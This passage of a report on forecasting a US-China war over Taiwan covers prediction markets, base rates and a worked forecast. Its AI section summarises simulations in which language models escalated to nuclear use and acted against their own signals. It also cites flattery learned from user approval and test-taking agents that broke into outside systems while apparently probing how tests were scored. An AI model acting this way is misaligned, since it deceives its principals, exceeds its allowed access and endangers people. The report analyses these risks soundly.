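| Will the People's Republic of China control at least half of Taiwan before 2030? (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 13% |
| Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030? (Manifold) | May 2026 | 32% |

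Metaculus forecasters halved their estimate for 2028 in about four months of 2025, far more than the passing of time would explain. They also considered a blockade more likely than an invasion, as the differences between the operations would suggest, although only 90 people answered the blockade question, compared with 886 for the invasion question. They gave China a much lower chance of controlling Taiwan than of attacking it, so they saw a substantial chance that an attack would fail or stop short of conquest.

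A forecaster can lower the November 2025 figure to account for the time that has passed without an invasion. If the risk was spread evenly, a 10 per cent chance over the 25 months to January 2028 leaves about 5 per cent for the remaining 13 months. The judgements American officials gave in March and October 2026 suggest a lower figure, though Paparo's remarks are a reason not to go much lower.

However, the risk is probably uneven over time. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, which resolves according to the Metaculus question, puts the chance at 32 per cent. Combined with the 10 per cent for 2028, this implies that if China has not invaded by then, there is about a 24 per cent chance that it will do so in 2028 or 2029. That estimate may well be too high, because it combines forecasts made by two groups at different times, and people betting play money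 have little reason to correct a price when the market will not pay out for years. But the crowds and the American officials agree that the danger rises after Taiwan's next presidential election, when Beijing will know whether waiting has brought unification any closer.

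## AI systems as advisers and sources of accident in a crisis

Leaders in a crisis over Taiwan would probably use AI to help make some decisions. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), armed forces already use it for intelligence analysis and decision support. AI could make governments behave more as the deterrence model predicts by giving leaders better estimates of a rival's resolve and of the cost of war. It could also have the opposite effect by giving bad advice, leaving leaders less time to think, or doing something that no leader ordered.

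### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which their makers have since replaced. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The scenarios loosely followed the early Cold War, and 12 of them set a deadline.

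On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps up this scale, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

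At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear strike or went further.

| Share of games (per cent) | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86 | 64 | 79 |
| Reached the level of all-out nuclear threats | 64 | 36 | 29 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 14 | 7 |
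| Won, with no deadline | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Won, with a deadline | 33 | 75 | 38 |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into a full exchange. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was reliable at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had signalled.

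Nuclear threats rarely worked in these games. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But every game began with one state pressing for advantage, so general deterrence had failed before the first move. The rules also gave territory to whichever side acted more forcefully, and a side that gained enough territory won, so escalating could make sense even for a player that would never risk real cities.

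GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. Payne suspects that its training rewarded harmless answers and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this. A simpler explanation, in terms of the basic model, is that the deadline sharply lowered the value of the status quo (S). Opponents who had learned from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint did not expect the change. In one game, Gemini expected a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to follow through on its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. A forecaster who relies on how a government behaved when it could wait might make the same mistake.

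Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up escalation, but this evidence comes from only three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude, both with high credibility, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of Gemini, both with low credibility, went nuclear even sooner, on turn 1. Two copies of GPT-5.2 had high credibility but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne's table still lists them as going nuclear on turn 6, so its figures seem to count signals as well as use.

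Payne's credibility ratings also differ from credibility in the basic model, which is q, the estimated chance that a defender will resist. The ratings partly reflect how well a player's actions matched its announcements. Two players who announce attacks and reliably carry them out will escalate quickly, as deterrence theorists would expect.

### How advice varies

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. About half the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put each question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

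In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Recommendations to threaten their use ranged from 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's result looks very different, even though both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the difference is that Payne measured the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used, while Jensen and colleagues measured the share of answers that recommended using them. If each player had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 45 per cent of 15-turn games, still far below Payne's 95 per cent. Payne's scoring rules and the presence of an opponent probably explain much of the rest.

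The benchmark's consistency results matter more for a government that wants advice. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In the probabilistic version of the basic model, a leader who followed such advice would have a larger σ, so their choices would be harder to predict.

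Inconsistent advice would also suit a leader who already wanted to attack. If a model recommends force one time in four, a leader who asks five times has a 76 per cent chance of hearing that recommendation at least once. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine; in a smaller review, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But an analyst who asks a model what a rival will do may get a stereotype. Wording mattered less. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic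 nuclear strike increased the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no clear effect on the other five.

Neither study compared the models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a fictional US-China crisis with no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would recommend.

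These simulations can show that a model which seems cautious in one setting may not be in another, which governments should know before they rely on one, but they cannot show how often governments would go to war. Payne found that the models' reasoning often resembled Schelling's and Jervis's. This is weak evidence that Schelling's and Jervis's theories describe real leaders, because the models learned from text that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. Payne also suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

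### The case for better intelligence

Some of the worst misjudgements in earlier crises came from poor information, which AI could improve. American estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961 show how much better information can help. In June, American agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the "missile gap" that had alarmed Washington turned out to favour the United States.

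AI can search far more images and messages than human analysts can, and in 2025 the best systems could already forecast almost as well as the best humans. An AI analyst also has no career to protect, unlike the officials who told Vladimir Putin what he wanted to hear. But developers train models partly on user approval, which can teach the models to flatter, so a leader who relies on AI could still get uncritical advice.

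Payne's tournament gives this argument mixed support. The models often described their opponents well, and in games without a deadline Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. Errors were larger when models underestimated an opponent, averaging between 135 and 179 points. Good self-assessment did not always lead to caution. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened an all-out nuclear strike on the same turn.

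If two governments used AI to reach similar estimates of who would win a war, they would be less likely to fight because of private information. But better estimates would not solve a commitment problem. In the earlier example of preventive war, a leader attacked if he put the chance of a collapse in his country's position above 29 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent and the leader believes it is 20 per cent, an AI that corrects the mistake will cause an attack.

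The 1961 correction had a similar drawback, because publicising it gave Khrushchev another reason to put missiles in Cuba. Better intelligence had improved Washington's estimate of the military balance, but it did not show how Moscow would react when American officials announced the new estimate.

### Less time to decide

*Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that AI may shorten the time to respond to a crisis and lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The two dangers can reinforce each other, because a leader with only a few minutes to consult a machine has little chance to question its output.

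Faster analysis should, on its own, give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a government has 30 minutes' warning of an attack and needs 20 to analyse it, leaving ten for a decision. AI that finishes the analysis in five minutes leaves 25. But if the rival uses AI to plan and hide its attack, and the warning shrinks to 12 minutes, leaders have only seven minutes to decide. Each government may feel safer with faster systems even if both end up with less time.

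Speed can also increase the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example based on Powell's work, an advantage of 30 percentage points ruled out any settlement, while an advantage of ten points would have allowed one. AI that helped an attacker find and hit targets faster could raise the advantage from ten points to 30.

In his tests with deadlines, Payne told the models when they would lose but did not give them less time to think. The results therefore show what happens when waiting looks hopeless, but they are not good evidence about decisions made in haste, such as when someone has seven minutes to study a radar screen.

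### Accidents that look like attacks

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have already caused incidents that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents.

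None of these break-ins led to an international crisis. If American AI agents had broken into a Chinese port or power company during a blockade of Taiwan, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect an attack. The United States would want access to such systems in a war, and governments also have reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects. Beijing could suspect a government operation even though the equipment belonged to an American company, because intelligence services often use civilian computers to hide their work.

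Investigators could look for signs of an accident. An agent that has strayed outside a test might choose targets of no military value or make little effort to hide, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But a skilled attacker could fake these signs, and a real accident could hit an important target.

Suppose that one in ten such break-ins is deliberate in calm times, and that in a crisis deliberate attacks become ten times as common while the number of accidents stays the same. The chance that a given break-in is deliberate then rises to 53 per cent. The other government calls to say it was an accident. It would make that call after 95 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of attacks, because lying is easy. Detailed records of the test would be more convincing. Suppose the government could supply them after half of accidents, but could forge them after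 only 5 per cent of attacks.

| What the victim knows | Chance that the break-in was deliberate |
|---|---|
| It happened in calm times | 10% |
| It happened in a crisis | 53% |
| It happened in a crisis, and the rival calls it an accident | 41% |
| It happened in a crisis, and the rival supplies detailed records | 10% |

A phone call alone helps only a little. China said the balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 was a weather balloon blown off course, and Washington rejected the explanation. After American forces shot it down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

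The side that had the accident may not want to explain it, either. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. To look more resolute, a government could similarly let a rival believe that an accident was deliberate. Payne also cites a 2025 experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which found that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because humans have less control over it. Such a threat is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. It could strengthen deterrence, but only by making an accidental war more likely.

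### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced written commitments to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council kept the usual term. Both said the next exchange would take place by or in November. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that the two countries had last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024.

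The sentences announcing the channel do not define an incident, name the officials who would handle one or set a deadline for reporting it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry also said the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The article described China's one-page statement as light on details.

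Lawfare, an American national security publication, gives examples of what such a channel could do. One military could tell the other that an AI system's actions were unintended, or both governments could work together when a third country's AI began seeking access to critical infrastructure. They might have only minutes to respond. The channel could build on the hotline the two governments set up in 1998 and the military link they added in 2008. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of problems, like those the two militaries have held on incidents at sea. Regular meetings would let officials agree in advance on which records to exchange, since records were decisive in the example above.

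The agreement on human control is less firm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

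The agreement deals with only some of the risk, even if both governments keep to it. A human who approves a strike after reading an AI's assessment is involved in the decision, even if the assessment is bad or the time is short. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That wording could allow an AI to steer a patrol drone or probe a foreign network without a human's approval, and an accident during either activity could start a crisis.

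## Building one forecast from both traditions

A forecaster can use rational-actor logic to work out what a well-informed government would do, and research on misperception to decide how far to trust the answer. The seven steps below combine the two in an invented example, estimating the chance that American and Chinese forces fight within a year of a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan.

### 1. Write a question that can be settled

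"Fighting" needs a definition because researchers count different things. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014, includes any threat, display or use of force by one state against another. By that standard, an American threat of force would be enough to count as fighting. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book of crisis case studies, count a war as a major-state war only when major states fight each other, which excludes Russia's war in Ukraine.

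A workable question would be: "Within 365 days of Chinese ships first turning back a merchant vessel under an announced inspection regime, will American and Chinese forces exchange fire and suffer at least 25 deaths between them?" This wording excludes accidents such as the April 2001 collision, when a Chinese fighter pilot died after hitting an American spy plane. The question should also name the news agencies whose reports will settle it.

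This forecast applies only if a quarantine happens. If the chance of a quarantine by 2030 is 20 per cent and the chance of fighting after one is 9 per cent, the chance of both is about 2 per cent.

### 2. Take a base rate

Most pairs of countries have no active dispute, so the chance that a random pair will fight this year is close to zero and of little use. In *Revenge of the Experts*, Rao (2026) recommends starting from crises instead. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project records cases in which leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises have involved no violence, a third have involved minor clashes, a quarter have involved serious clashes, and 17 per cent have reached full-scale war.

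The ICB figures cover all states. Among major states, 31 of 257 militarised disputes, or 12 per cent, became wars. These figures come from a table in Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), reproduced in *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a blog post for students.

| Group | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crises since 1945 | Full-scale war | 17% |
| Crises that opened with violence | Serious clashes or war | 61% |
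| Crises that opened with mobilisation or a show of force | Serious clashes or war | 19% |
| Crises that opened with verbal, political or economic acts | Serious clashes or war | 23% |
| Crises in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence | Serious clashes or war | 69% |
| Crises with lower stakes | Serious clashes or war | 37% |
| Major-state disputes after an arms race | War | 26% |
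| Major-state disputes without an arms race | War | 8% |

The arms-race figures measure military build-ups in earlier years, not mobilisation during a crisis, and they depend heavily on how researchers count. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 82 per cent of disputes after an arms race led to war, compared with 4 per cent of other disputes. Paul Diehl's figures in 1983 were 23 and 12 per cent. One reason the two studies differ is that Wallace split the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of states. Sample's result held when she removed the disputed pairs, and the blog post finds a similar gap in newer data on rival states, 21 per cent against 8.

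Mobilisation as an opening move does not raise the rate, perhaps because governments often mobilise to bargain. Greece mobilised in 1880, and the great powers made the Ottoman Empire hand over Thessaly. It mobilised again in 1897 and lost the war that followed. Travlos (2019), in *Mobilization Follies in International Relations*, lists 54 mobilisations that may have been bargaining moves and ended without war, and 16 that ended in war. These numbers are not a base rate, because Travlos collected all the peaceful mobilisations in two datasets but only a sample of wars.

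Secret mobilisation is a worse sign than public mobilisation. Lai, in *The Effects of Different Types of Military Mobilization*, used ICB data to show that war is likely when a state mobilises privately to gain surprise. Public mobilisation is harder to interpret. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, explains that it costs money whatever happens, which helps make a threat believable, but also improves the chance of winning a war. States can still bluff. Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What is Escalation?*, examined 475 crises and found that mobilisation usually came early, while mediation and unconditional offers tended to come near the end. They warn that these are correlations, so mediation may only accompany a crisis that is already winding down.

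The forecaster then has to adjust the rate for the specific case. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found that disputes over territory are more likely to lead to war, which is a reason to raise the estimate. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that opponents of nuclear-armed states show restraint in using violence, so a nuclear-armed party is a reason to lower it. None of the four nuclear-era crises in Vasquez and Owsiak's book became a war between major states, but this is weak evidence for a lower rate. One of the four is a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, and even if the true rate were 12 per cent, four crises in a row would end without war 60 per cent of the time.

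*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts nuclear crises by whether either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. By these tests, a Taiwan crisis probably resembles Cuba in 1962 more than the 2017 stand-off between Indian and Chinese troops at Doklam, because American strikes on Chinese missile bases could hit nuclear forces by mistake.

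A quarantine most resembles a crisis that opens with a show of force, so the example starts at 19 per cent. But that figure counts fighting between any of the parties, and China and Taiwan could fight while the United States stayed out. If American forces would join about half of such fights, the base rate for this question is about 10 per cent.

### 3. Decide whether a challenge has already been made

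A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan would be a challenge, so general deterrence will already have failed by the time the forecast question applies. The decades in which China left Taiwan's trade alone are then weak evidence for the forecast, and Beijing will presumably have already taken into account the American response it expects.

The forecaster also has to work out who is trying to deter whom. An American demand that China lift the quarantine is compellence. If Washington then sends warships to escort merchant vessels, China will be trying to deter the escorts from coming through.

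How the challenge began also matters. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. When a challenger opened without violence, its target was more likely to reply without violence if the challenger had a large military budget or many allies. China's military budget is therefore a reason to expect Taiwan not to shoot first, but a modest one, because only five of the 18 patterns they predicted appeared in the data. There are also exceptions, such as in 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian jet that had briefly crossed the border.

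### 4. Estimate costs and benefits as the leader sees them

Suppose American warships are escorting a convoy towards Taiwan and China's leaders have to decide whether to open fire. The forecaster should base the forecast's inputs on what those leaders say, write and prepare for, and give each input a range of values.

| Input, as Beijing sees it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Americans fight back | 50% | 70% | 90% |
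| Harm from fighting them | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Harm from letting the convoy through | 10 | 20 | 30 |

If the Americans turn back, Beijing gains 30. With the middle values, firing is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 60, or −33. Letting the convoy through is worth −20, so Beijing holds its fire.

Using only the low and high values gives eight combinations, and Beijing fires in three of them. Several extreme values are unlikely to occur together, so this does not mean the chance that Beijing fires is three in eight. In all three, Beijing thinks there is only an even chance that the Americans will fight back. The forecaster should therefore put most of the remaining effort into finding out what Beijing believes about American resolve.

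### 5. Give weight to the ways the estimate can fail

The estimate in step 4 could be wrong because Beijing underrates the costs or because it thinks waiting will be worse. The example therefore divides the possibilities into three cases:

| Leaders in Beijing | Weight | Chance of fighting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-sighted: they see the costs much as the analyst does | 70% | 3% | 2.1 points |
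| Overconfident: they underrate the costs | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points |
| Hurried: they think time is running out | 10% | 40% | 4.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 9.1% |

These figures are illustrative, and the chance of fighting in each case has to account for accidents and American decisions. The total is close to the base rate of 10 per cent. If the total had been 1 or 40 per cent, the forecaster would have needed a good reason for the difference.

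Hurried leaders contribute the most to the total even though they are the least likely. They might expect American AI to make Taiwan much harder to take, or conclude from its next election that peaceful unification has become impossible. An analyst who considered only clear-sighted leaders would forecast 3 per cent.

Role-play, country experts and a pre-mortem can all help to set the weights. In a role-play, teams play Beijing, Washington, Taipei and Tokyo, each with a private briefing. Before every move, the Beijing team writes down how likely it thinks the Americans are to fight and how much a war would hurt. These notes are more useful than the final result because they show how players under pressure come to judge the harm. If the Beijing team badly underrates the harm in three of 12 games, that suggests a weight of about 25 per cent for the possibility that leaders are overconfident.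 But with so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent, and the players are not Chinese leaders. Role-players beat game theorists in Green's tests, but those tests involved predicting decisions, not leaders' private beliefs.

Country experts know more about those beliefs. The forecaster should ask them who briefs Xi Jinping, what happens to officers who bring bad news, and what Chinese military writers say about American resolve, because asking them whether there will be a war wastes much of what they know. Each expert should give weights for the three cases before hearing the others, so that the most senior person does not sway the rest. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* recommends keeping what a theory says about wars in general separate from what is known about the case at hand. It also warns against treating a lack of evidence as evidence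 of absence. If the experts have seen no sign of overconfidence because they cannot see inside the leadership, they should hardly lower the weight they give it.

The team can use a pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, to look for possibilities that everyone has missed. They imagine that a year has passed and American and Chinese forces are fighting, and each member writes down how it happened. Most of the stories should fit one of the three cases. If several do not, perhaps because the fighting begins with a Japanese ship or a runaway AI agent, the forecast needs a fourth case or a higher chance of fighting in the existing ones. Vivid stories can make war seem too likely, so the team should also imagine that the year passed quietly and explain why.

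### 6. List the signs that would separate the cases

A useful sign is much more likely in one case than in another. Angry speeches fail this test, because leaders of all three kinds would make them. The forecaster should write down the likelihood of each sign before looking for it:

| Sign within three months | Clear-sighted | Overconfident | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| China calls up reservists and requisitions civilian ferries | 10% | 40% | 60% |
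| China moves state assets out of reach of Western sanctions | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The second sign comes from Russia's failure to protect its money from sanctions before it invaded Ukraine. Leaders who expect severe sanctions but mean to fight anyway would try to do this first, while overconfident leaders might not bother.

Historical data cannot supply these likelihoods. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Ripsman and colleagues, 2022) identifies several obstacles to finding what tips a dispute into a full crisis, including the small number of cases, poor data and strategic behavior by states. If everyone knew that requisitioned ferries meant war, a government planning an attack would try to hide them, and a bluffing one would display them.

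### 7. Update

Suppose China mobilises. Multiplying each weight by the likelihood that such leaders would mobilise gives 7 points for clear-sighted leaders, 8 for overconfident leaders and 6 for hurried ones, a total of 21. Dividing each by 21 gives new weights of 33, 38 and 29 per cent, and the chance of fighting rises from 9.1 to about 18 per cent. If three months pass without mobilisation, the chance of fighting falls from 9.1 to about 7 per cent.

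The forecast is about 30 per cent if China mobilises and moves its assets, and about 15 per cent if it mobilises but leaves them exposed. Both figures are based on the assumption that the two signs are independent within each case. If a single order could produce both, the forecaster should give the second less weight.

The forecast changes with its assumptions as follows:

| Change to the example | Before mobilisation | After mobilisation |
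|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 18% |
| Weights of 85, 10 and 5 per cent | 6% | 13% |
| Weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | 14% | 23% |
| Hurried leaders have a 20 per cent chance of fighting, not 40 | 7% | 12% |
| Hurried leaders have a 60 per cent chance of fighting | 11% | 24% |
| Clear-sighted leaders have a 1 per cent chance of fighting, not 3 | 8% | 17% |
| Clear-sighted leaders mobilise 30 per cent of the time, not 10 | 9% | 12% |
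| All the weight on clear-sighted leaders | 3% | 3% |

The forecast depends mostly on how likely the leaders are to be hurried rather than clear-sighted, and on how likely hurried leaders are to fight. It changes little if clear-sighted leaders have a 3 per cent chance of fighting rather than 1 per cent, although analysts who rely on deterrence theory spend most of their effort estimating that chance. How often clear-sighted leaders mobilise to bargain also matters, because if they do so often, mobilisation is weaker evidence that leaders are hurried.

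The 18 per cent also depends on the assumption that mobilisation shows what kind of leaders are in charge but does not otherwise make fighting more likely. However, a government that means to fight will usually mobilise first. If fighting never happened without mobilisation, the whole 9.1 per cent would fall within the 21 per cent of cases in which China mobilises, and the forecast after mobilisation would be 43 per cent. Some clashes could begin by accident, without mobilisation, so the right figure is probably between 18 and 43 per cent. A forecaster who thinks accidents are rare should be nearer the top of that range.

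### Putting misperception claims to the test

Critics can object that the misperception tradition can explain any outcome. It can attribute a Chinese attack to leaders' overconfidence and Chinese restraint to their exaggerating the danger. Ward makes a similar complaint in *Can We Predict Politics?* (2016) about political scientist Daniel Altman's 2015 theory that false optimism causes war. Ward says Altman illustrated the theory with Pearl Harbor but did not really test it or look for counterexamples. He wants scholars to make more predictions, partly so they can discard bad theories.

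The objection is fair when scholars identify the misperception only after they know the result. A forecaster can meet it by giving a claim of misperception no weight until its supporters have stated:

- which belief is wrong, and in which direction
- what outsiders should see if the claim is true, and by what date
- how likely that sign would be if the claim were false

Suppose an analyst claims that Beijing does not expect American forces to intervene, and predicts that China will therefore leave its aircraft exposed at coastal bases for the first 30 days of the quarantine. Satellite images can test this prediction. The analyst gives the prediction an 80 per cent chance of coming true if the claim is true, and a sceptic gives it a 40 per cent chance if the claim is false. If the claim starts with a weight of 20 per cent, that weight rises to 33 per cent if the aircraft stay and falls to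 8 per cent if China moves them. If the analyst had said that either result would fit the claim, neither could have changed its weight.

Supporters of rational-actor logic have to meet the same standard. After an attack, they can always say that the leaders must have wanted Taiwan more than anyone realised. The ranges in step 4 guard against this, as long as the forecaster records them before the crisis is over.

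One sign in one crisis is weak evidence, but forecasters can collect more without waiting for a war. Military drills, export controls and summit deadlines come up several times a year, and analysts can make dated predictions about each. An analyst who has given 20 such signs an 80 per cent chance should find that about 16 appeared. If only eight did, forecasters should give the analyst's claims about Beijing much less weight when a quarantine begins.
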